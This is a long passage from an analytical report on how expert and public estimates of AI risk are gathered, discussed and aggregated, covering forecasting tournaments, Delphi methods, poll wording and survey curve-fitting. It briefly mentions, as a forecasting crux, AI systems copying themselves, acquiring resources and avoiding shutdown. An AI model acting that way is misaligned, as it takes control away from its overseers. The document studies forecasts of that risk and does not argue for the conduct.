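Dropout can also change a group's median when nobody changes their forecast. Suppose ten AI experts begin at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, so their median is 6%. If only those at 1%, 2%, 3%, 7% and 20% stay, the median falls to 3%, although each of them has kept the same number. Comparing only the people who finished would remove this problem, but they would still be an unusual group. The same commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to believe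 arguments for AI risk. For superforecasters, by contrast, joining a forecasting tournament is normal.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger's explanation was that people held strong beliefs and the other side's arguments did not persuade them. In some exchanges, an expert relied on the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion made no further progress. The format did sometimes work on other questions, where someone would point out a forgotten fact and the other person would revise their forecast.

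In the published paper, Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for why months of argument did not change participants' forecasts. Participants may have mostly looked for evidence that supported their own view, and done so more freely when the outcome was further away and less likely to embarrass them. Nobody will ever confront them with their forecasts for 2100. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk thought other people's long-range AI forecasts were higher than they were. People who think the rest of the group mostly agrees with them have less reason to reconsider.

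Several participants blamed the medium. In comments on the announcement, one said that good conversations had often changed their beliefs, but perhaps never in a written thread with delayed replies, and that they had wanted calls to work out why people disagreed. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Their team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and they thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Anonymity should reduce the pressure to agree with important people, but here it also seems to have made people less willing to engage.

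Commenters also suggested that strong team identities may have made participants more stubborn. Experts and superforecasters had time during the second stage to form separate group identities before they met. A tournament could test this by assigning a random half of its participants directly to mixed teams.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that discussion became unproductive after a couple of weeks and that the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. The prizes may not have helped either, because they rewarded people for writing explanations that teammates found useful but not for noticing that they had been wrong.

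The first forecasts may also have been less independent than they look. The tournament's notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were 5% and the others were "1 in 10", "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts probably read the notes before forecasting. If so, the list may have partly anchored their opening median of 6% before any discussion began.

### Eight weeks between opponents

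The institute's next project, a 2023 adversarial collaboration, removed several of these obstacles. Its 22 participants focused only on AI, had moderators, and talked on video calls as well as in writing. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

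| | XPT, extinction by 2100 | Adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Less worried group | 0.5% → 0.38% | 0.10% → 0.12% |
| More worried group | 6% → 3% | 25% → 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 → 2.6 | 24.9 → 19.9 |
| Ratio of the medians | 12 → 8 | 250 → 167 |

This time the two medians moved toward each other, but the skeptics' moved by only 0.02 points. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited an outside development, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The project had no comparison group of people who simply answered twice, so it is impossible to say how much of the five-point fall would have happened anyway.

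Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which the organisers took as moderate evidence that the two had not misunderstood each other. More time might still have helped, but Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

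So most of the disagreement is about matters that nobody can settle by 2030. The organisers identified four:

- how long it will take AI to far exceed humans at everything relevant;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every living person would remain hard even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The two groups' views rested on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of humans, whose arrival on most continents led to the extinction of many large animals, and was more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

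One result does suggest that groups influence their members. For both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. The organisers think people would mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but acknowledge that deference could play a part.

Beliefs may typically change little in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars from many of these projects on whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported that someone had, 24% that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both theories had become more precise.

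### An hour at Harvard

Estimates moved faster at the Harvard event, where the listeners had committed to much less. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and prompting him to explain his case. The audience asked questions for about 13 more minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

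Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports as a move from 50% to 70%. The bands exaggerate the change because the median of 89 people is the 45th answer in order, so a few people crossing the 60% line can move the reported figure by 20 points. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people (61%) stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

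The survey's other weaknesses affect the level of the answers more than the change between the two surveys. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are probably more worried than most, but this selection applied equally to both surveys. Both surveys also included an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which presumably raised the estimates both times, although it may have had more effect after people had spent an hour imagining that future.

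The lack of a control group mainly makes it hard to tell how much the talk's arguments changed people's answers. People who have just heard a speaker argue for one answer may feel some pressure to give it, even anonymously. Being asked the same question twice may also have changed some answers, as it may have in the public's second survey on extinction. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, so the speaker helped to analyse the effect of the talk. Some people answered only one survey (40 the first and 24 the second), and we don't know whether the talk had persuaded those who skipped the second.

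For an event of this size, a second audience that answered twice, with an unrelated lecture in between, would be a better control than surveying a random half of the original audience before the talk and the other half after it. With about 65 people in each half and answers as varied as these, a difference of eight or nine points could easily arise by chance, so a real shift of six points would be hard to detect.

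There was no control, but the changes varied with how much people had already heard about the subject. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. People reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, when some may have felt less knowledgeable than they would have an hour before. But if pressure to please the speaker caused most of the change, experts should have raised their estimates too, unless they resist such pressure better.

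This fits the two longer projects, where the AI specialists and superforecasters had mostly heard the arguments already and so learned little from discussion.

### Delphi and other structured methods

Structured group methods are meant to let people share information without pressure to agree. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the best-known one, the Delphi method, in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again, usually over several rounds. The group's answer is the median of the last round.

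In an early application of the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five rounds. Nobody has been able to check whether the second range was more accurate.

Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed controlled studies that tested the Delphi method on questions whose answers can be checked. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people working alone in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear how far the advantage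 extends to experts forecasting something new.

Feedback can also do harm. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw the others' answers or the average, and some saw nothing. Those who got feedback gave more similar answers and became more confident, but as a group they were no more accurate.

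Teamwork did improve accuracy in the tournaments that first identified superforecasters. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the teams were 23% more accurate in the first year. The XPT also used online teams and written reasons, so the format alone doesn't explain why it went differently. An important difference is that most of the earlier questions resolved within months, so team members could find out who had been right and start listening to them. Combining forecasts can also improve accuracy without any discussion. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that on the XPT questions that have resolved, the participants' median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

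The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer method that combines private answers with discussion. Each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' anonymous estimates, discusses the differences, and makes a second private estimate. The coordinator then averages the second estimates. The experts don't have to agree. They talk mainly to share evidence and to check whether they have all read the question the same way.

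The second purpose could be very useful for estimating AI timelines. Some ESPAI respondents may think that full automation of labor requires employers to adopt the machines, and at least one LEAP panelist misread a question about vote shares. Ten minutes of conversation would probably uncover such misreadings, and any resulting change in the estimates would be a correction rather than persuasion.

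Few people have used these methods to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The oldest example is probably a RAND Delphi study by Theodore Gordon and Helmer, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Its panel on automation expected that by about 1990 a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, but no machine was close by then. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2021), used Delphi to rank research questions about forecasting, not to produce dates. The XPT is the nearest modern equivalent. Like a Delphi study, it had private first answers, several rounds and written reasons, but its teams argued with one another directly instead of receiving only a summary from a coordinator.

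### Interviews and online forms

Specialists in expert judgment have traditionally collected estimates in face-to-face interviews, where the interviewer can explain the question and ask why a range is so narrow. The large AI surveys use online forms, which cost far less. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, compared the two methods with student volunteers at the University of Massachusetts. The students estimated quantities whose true values would become known, including attendance at a basketball game, a film's opening weekend and a day's high temperature.

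Cruickshank expected interviews and the online form to produce the same middle estimates, but expected interviews to produce wider ranges, better accuracy and fewer people settling for a passable answer. Where the two formats were directly comparable, the results did not differ significantly. The online form was interactive and carefully designed, so this result may not apply to an ordinary questionnaire. The students were not experts, and their questions were about far more familiar things than the arrival of HLMI. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers to an interview or a form.

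### The median, the spread or neither

On subjects other than AI, people's answers fairly reliably move closer together when they see what others said. Whether the median also improves depends on what they learn from one another. On AI risk, most of the disagreement between informed groups has remained after discussion, and the medians have moved by amounts that news or dropout could explain. Answers within each group also still varied very widely at the end of the XPT. Among newcomers, an hour-long talk may move the median noticeably, probably in the direction the speaker argues. A figure from people who have just attended an event should therefore come with a note of what they heard there.

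LEAP could test much of this with an experiment. Its organisers could ask all the experts for their probability of an AI catastrophe and then divide them at random into three groups. The first would answer again a month later, to show how much answers change without any contact. The second would see the panel's median and a summary of the reasons before answering again, as in Delphi. The third would discuss the question by video in groups of four and then answer privately. If the second and third groups changed their answers equally, discussion would add little to seeing the median and the reasons. If only the third group changed its answers, and its members reported that they had first interpreted the question differently from one another, some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk would turn out to be about the wording.

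## Wording effects in surveys of the public

Members of the public usually answer poll questions in a few seconds without discussing them first, and pollsters rarely ask them for a probability. Most polls on AI ask whether something is likely, how concerned people are, whether they agree with a statement, or which issues matter most to them. These types of question can produce very different results for the same public.

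### Likely, at risk or concerned

In October 2025, Yahoo News and the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Seven months later, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of them thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The highest figure, 73%, is the share who were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

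| Poll | Event | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | AI as a potential threat to human survival | Concerned | 73% |

Both of the lower figures are shares of people who called the event likely, yet one is twice the other. "Destroy humanity" may be a looser phrase than "extinction", since it could include the ruin of civilisation with some people surviving. But the surveys also sampled different groups (all adults and registered voters) and took place on different dates.

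The 73% is easier to understand, because a person can be concerned about an event without thinking it likely. The timing probably raised the figure too. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Days later a colleague estimated a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and the story was reported worldwide.

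Headlines can change the wording again. In another poll that month, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same day, apparently about the same poll, but a person can see a moderate risk without fearing it much. The figure can also be confused with a result from the 2025 Yahoo poll, in which 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control, a different event.

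YouGov has asked about the same worry in almost the same words each time. In 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely moved, from 45% to 44%. A change of wording can't explain a shift that appears in only one group.

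In a separate 2026 survey, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology", and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. AI is a technology, so anyone worried that AI would do this should share this concern. Yet 41% is lower than the September figure for conservatives, the less worried group. Perhaps "AI" brings a particular danger to mind, as "inability to control" did for the ESPAI respondents, while "technology" brings to mind only phones and computers. The September news could also explain the gap, because YouGov didn't randomly assign the two wordings within one sample.

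### Statements people can agree with

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. About 57% of a second random group agreed with the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame. At least a sixth of the public must have been ready to agree with either statement.

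The Yahoo poll shows something similar within one sample. In it, 63% of respondents thought AI likely to escape human control, and 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central (2025). These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents gave both answers. The answers can be consistent, since people could lose control of a machine less intelligent than themselves, and "somewhat likely" may mean less than an even chance. But many who gave both answers had probably not compared the two statements and found each plausible when they read it.

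A one-sided question presents one position, and a balanced question also presents the other side. Schuman and Presser found that adding "or oppose" to a question changed the answers little, while adding an actual argument for the other side often moved them. The best-known statement on AI extinction, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and signed by leading researchers and company heads, is one-sided. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and then places AI next to pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions no drawbacks and no other uses for the effort, so it is hard to disagree with unless one thinks the risk is fanciful.

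The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 rated this statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports agreement of about 40%, 70% and 93% in different samples. All the samples saw the same wording, so who is asked can matter at least as much as how the question is worded. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to see either this statement or a balanced version, such as one that asks whether governments should give priority to preventing extinction or to reducing harms that AI already causes.

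### Asking without offering an answer

People answering an open-ended question mention only what comes to mind. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). When respondents had to give a number for AI's effect on employment, 66% predicted fewer jobs and 24% predicted more. Respondents also described in writing how they expected AI and automation to affect the labour market, and a language model classified 37% of these answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 30% were "don't know" or impossible to classify.

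Pessimists are two-thirds of the public by one method and a little over a third by the other. If we leave out the 30%, pessimists make up about half of the written answers, which closes only part of the gap. The number question doesn't allow the answer "some jobs will go and others will appear", so a respondent who thinks this has to work out a net figure on the spot.

Questions about priorities produce much lower figures. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain points out that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% of voters held that belief and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, so on these figures they are hardly more likely than voters in general to name AI as a leading issue. Free Systems' *The Politics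 of Jobless Prosperity*, written in May 2026, similarly observes that AI had not reached Americans' top 20 issues, although it had been the fastest riser in January.

Many of the 27% may not believe that AI could cause extinction in the way they believe that rents are too high. They may also think that their vote can't affect the risk. Either way, a list of issues makes respondents weigh AI against other concerns, while a question about extinction prompts people who weren't thinking about AI to consider it.

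Limiting how many dangers respondents can choose from a list can also lower the share who choose each one. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three things most likely to cause human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34% and a pandemic by 26%. A respondent who worried about four dangers had to leave one out, and someone who thought extinction practically impossible could still choose three. The shares therefore rank the dangers, and they can't be compared with the share of people who call any one of them likely.

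### A nearer date, a human-sounding verb, a failure described in advance

None of these comparisons between polls uses random assignment. A few recent experiments do, and in most of them changing what people read made little difference.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing their jobs when they hear that powerful AI is close. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with only the forecast year (2026, 2030 or 2060) differing between them. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

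The main result of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) is that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of the policies. The three forecast groups combined were somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment than the group without a forecast, but their policy preferences were the same. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, whereas one would expect nearer dates to raise it more if nearness were frightening. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible than a claim about the next two years. They call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

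Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles about AI into two versions that gave the same facts in different language. For example, the anthropomorphic version stated that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The articles covered either language models or the recommendation systems behind sites such as Netflix, which made four groups of 162 to 191 people. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including one that compared AI's likely power with that of nuclear weapons. The analysis covers 815 Americans, who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages.

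Human-sounding language made no clear difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people could lose control of AI, who is responsible when it causes harm, and whether it is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so they can support a finding of no effect, which an ordinary failure to find a difference cannot. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The sample of about 360 people on each side was too small to rule out slight effects, since a gap of less than roughly 0.15 standard deviations could easily be chance.

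Readers of the catastrophe articles came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is very strong, as the data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not. The second result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading and this analysis had no comparison group, so part of the change may come from the questions. The evidence on loss of control, the subject of the articles, was inconclusive.

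Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, compared people who had to imagine how a chatbot could fail with people who were told how it failed. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as asking it for legal advice in a dispute over a fence. A random half of the 960 participants read only the situation and described something that could go wrong. The others also read what went wrong, for example that Waso cited a law that didn't exist. All participants then named a possible consequence and rated how likely it was.

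Li and colleagues conclude that people tended to name the same risks whether they imagined a failure or read about one. In the fence scenario, 14 people who imagined a failure mentioned legal trouble, as did 17 who read about one. Their results table lists every risk that at least a fifth of a group mentioned, but in at least ten of the 24 scenarios the two groups' lists have nothing in common. When the chatbot was looking up fun places to visit, people who imagined a failure mostly thought of wasted time, while those who read that it had given out a stranger's name, email address and phone number mostly thought of privacy.

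Only about 20 people read each version of a scenario, so a gap of up to 30 percentage points between two versions could be due to chance, and Li and colleagues don't report a formal test of the format's effect. The pattern is still plausible, because describing a failure should influence people's answers much more if they wouldn't have thought of it than if they already expected it.

Scenarios of either kind seem to prompt people to name more harms than a general question does. Before reading a scenario, the same people explained their opinion of generative AI's impact. Only 12.8% mentioned job losses and 11.6% the environment, while 42.9% wrote only positive things. After reading one, they also named physical, financial and legal harms, and mostly thought them likely. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier survey that listed risks in the abstract, where respondents rated most of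 them unlikely.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated each kind of outcome.

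The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the project's best evidence that the headlines distract from present harms, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested (p = .051). In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

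Throughout, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The experiments are fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about bias or misinformation, at least for a few minutes. But people who rate each harm separately can rate them all highly, whereas time, money and newspaper space are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against such distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open whether it happens in funding and regulation.

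Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. Its explanations include people's reluctance to think about death and the risk's lack of any connection to their own lives.

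### Why some changes do nothing

Menon and Zhang's explanation is that the beliefs are stable, so people who have already decided whether their job is safe don't reconsider after reading a paragraph that mentions 2030. That fits beliefs about one's own job, which most people have thought about, but it fits other beliefs about AI less well. Liberals' concern about extinction rose by 19 points in three years, and the catastrophe articles changed opinions of AI's effect on society in under an hour.

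Weak treatments are at least as good an explanation. Menon and Zhang's three forecasts contained the same alarming news and differed in one number. Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the content the same. Their readers had to pass a comprehension test, so inattention can't explain the null result, but many presumably took "how they think" as a figure of speech. Battiston and colleagues used a much stronger treatment, a three-paragraph political statement that argued a case and promised matching policies.

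Reading a statement about AI and automation changed opinion moderately. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on the issue. A pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A balanced statement that combined the two cases still raised it by 4.0. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they wrote down their reasons, though some may have been repeating what they had just read.

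Menon and Zhang's null result on policy demands can rule out a large effect of the date, such as 15 points, but not one of 2 or 3. If their four groups were about equal, each had some 610 people, and on a yes-or-no question a gap of 5 or 6 points between two groups could be chance. The study would probably have missed an effect as small as that of Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement, which took groups of nearly 3,000 to detect.

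Coarse scales could also hide changes in opinion, as wide percentage bands do. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment partly tests this, because it asked about AI's capability to cause existential harm on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. The coarse scale was not hiding change in this case, since the finer one showed a smaller effect. Ratings rose by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, about 3% of its length, compared with 6% on the five-point scale, and the ten-point result was no longer statistically significant after correction.

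### Ratings and numbers

A rating scale labels each step, so people can answer without knowing anything about probabilities. This keeps answers steady but can hide changes in people's estimates. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction falls from 5% to 0.5% may well remain "somewhat concerned", so a rating would miss a tenfold drop that a question asking for a number would record. But asking for a number gives people little guidance on how large their answer should be, and the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction went from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed the format and added examples. A null result for ratings therefore doesn't show that people's numerical estimates would have stayed the same.

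What people say they will do can differ greatly from what they do. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation. The survey then gave them a link to the petition on Change.org, and about 3% of the sample signed.

Ratings of a risk are more useful when people rate several risks at once. In an early survey by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, Americans rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. They gave "harmful consequences of AI" an average likelihood of 45%. That figure means little by itself, since some harm from AI was practically certain, but respondents applied much the same scale to every risk, so it can be compared with the others. AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood, well below natural disasters at 69%, and only climate change got a lower average for impact.

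## From many answers to one headline number

The ESPAI calculated its headline date of 2047 from three numbers given by each of the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question. The numbers were years for half of the researchers and percentages for the other half. The ESPAI team turned each person's numbers into a curve and then combined the curves. Adamczewski points out that without curves, analysts could not combine the two formats, or compare the percentages from one wave with those from the next, because "in 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 one.

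### Three points and a curve with two settings

The gamma curve the team fits has two adjustable settings, scale and shape. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the time until every date. The shape sets the proportions between those times, such as how many times further away the 90% date is than the 50% date. An analyst can adjust the two settings to make the curve pass through any two of a respondent's points, but that leaves no setting to adjust for the third.

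Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma distribution has a 50% date twice as far away as its 10% date only if its shape parameter is about 4.5. It then reaches 90% at about 1.76 times its 50% date, which here means 35 years instead of 100. A gamma curve that reaches 90% closer to 100 years has to miss at least one of the other two points.

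A gamma curve fits many answers much better. The median answers in 2023 were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, and a gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% at about 53 years.

When no curve fits exactly, the ESPAI team chooses the curve with the smallest total squared gap between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that the worst of these curves match two points and are barely affected by the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

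Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor and tried two remedies. One was a measure of error that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. The other was a family of "flexible" curves that Adamczewski designed to pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined curve much. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, but a good part of the reason is probably that most of the original fits were acceptable.

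### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

An analyst can combine respondents' curves by averaging their probabilities for each year or their years for each probability. Suppose one researcher is sure HLMI will arrive in the 2030s, another is sure it will arrive in the 2070s, and each thinks every moment of their decade equally likely. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040, no further chance for thirty years, and the other 50% in the 2070s. Averaging their years gives a curve that runs from 2050 to 2060, a decade in which neither researcher expects HLMI.

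The average date is 2055 whether we average the probabilities or the years. According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, the two methods give the same average date in general, and averaging the years always gives a narrower curve. A narrower curve can still be the better forecast, for example if the two researchers are making opposite mistakes about the same date.

Averaging years fails for AI timelines for a simpler reason: a few people write enormous numbers or "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For FAOL, where about 387 people answered in years, three "never" answers, each recorded as 100 million years, would account for almost all of the mean of 784,000 years.

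The team therefore averages probabilities, so a person who answers "never" counts as 0% in each year's average. Adamczewski instead takes the median probability for each year. Adamczewski chose the median only for convenience, because taking the median year for each probability gives the same curve.

The mean and the median can differ a lot when opinion is lopsided. Suppose five people put the chance of reaching a milestone by some early year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the two high answers pull the mean up to 28%. For a later year they answer 10%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the median is 95%, but the two low answers pull the mean down to 73%. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations. Median curves begin lower and end higher than mean curves, so they make the group look more certain about the timing.

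### Odds, and why zeros break them

The arithmetic mean barely reflects the difference between a small chance and a tiny one. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person instead says 0.1%, a tenth as likely, the mean is 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds reacts much more. The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 10% becomes 1/9. With two people, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the square root, and turns the result back into a probability:

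√(1/99 × 1/9) ≈ 0.0335, and 0.0335 / 1.0335 ≈ 3.2%.

With 0.1% in place of 1%, the first term becomes 1/999 and the answer falls to about 1.0%.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

That sensitivity is useful if the person who said 0.1% has good reason to be so confident, and harmful if they are merely overconfident.

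An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so one such answer makes the group's result 0% however many people disagree. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If a group contains both, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents typed 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year some of the fitted curves are also so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly 0% or 100%.

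An analyst could replace every answer below some floor with the floor, but the result then depends heavily on the floor chosen. If one person says 0% and another says 10%, their combined answer is 3.2% with a floor of 1%, 1.0% with a floor of 0.1%, and 0.3% with a floor of 0.01%. Adamczewski rejected the method for headline figures for this reason, but used it to interpret the ESPAI team's arithmetic mean. For HLMI and FAOL, the arithmetic mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%. Adamczewski considers those limits extreme, since the survey itself asks people for the dates by which they expect a 10% and a 90% chance.

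### The 2023 answers, analysed again

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the flexible curves and the median, and merges the answers about tasks and occupations. More people answered the question about tasks, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI team's method, tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
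| ESPAI team's method, occupations (FAOL) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the team's method gives 2110 for the middle FAOL date, where the published figure is 2116.)

The merged 80% date is earlier than both of the dates it replaces. Merging alone could not do that if the analyst averaged probabilities, because the average of two curves always lies between them. The shift must come almost entirely from the switch to the median, which does not reflect the many people who think full automation of labor is unlikely even in the distant future. For each question separately, Adamczewski's settings give nearly the same 50% date as the team's, so merging probably explains most of the move in that date from 2047 to 2073.

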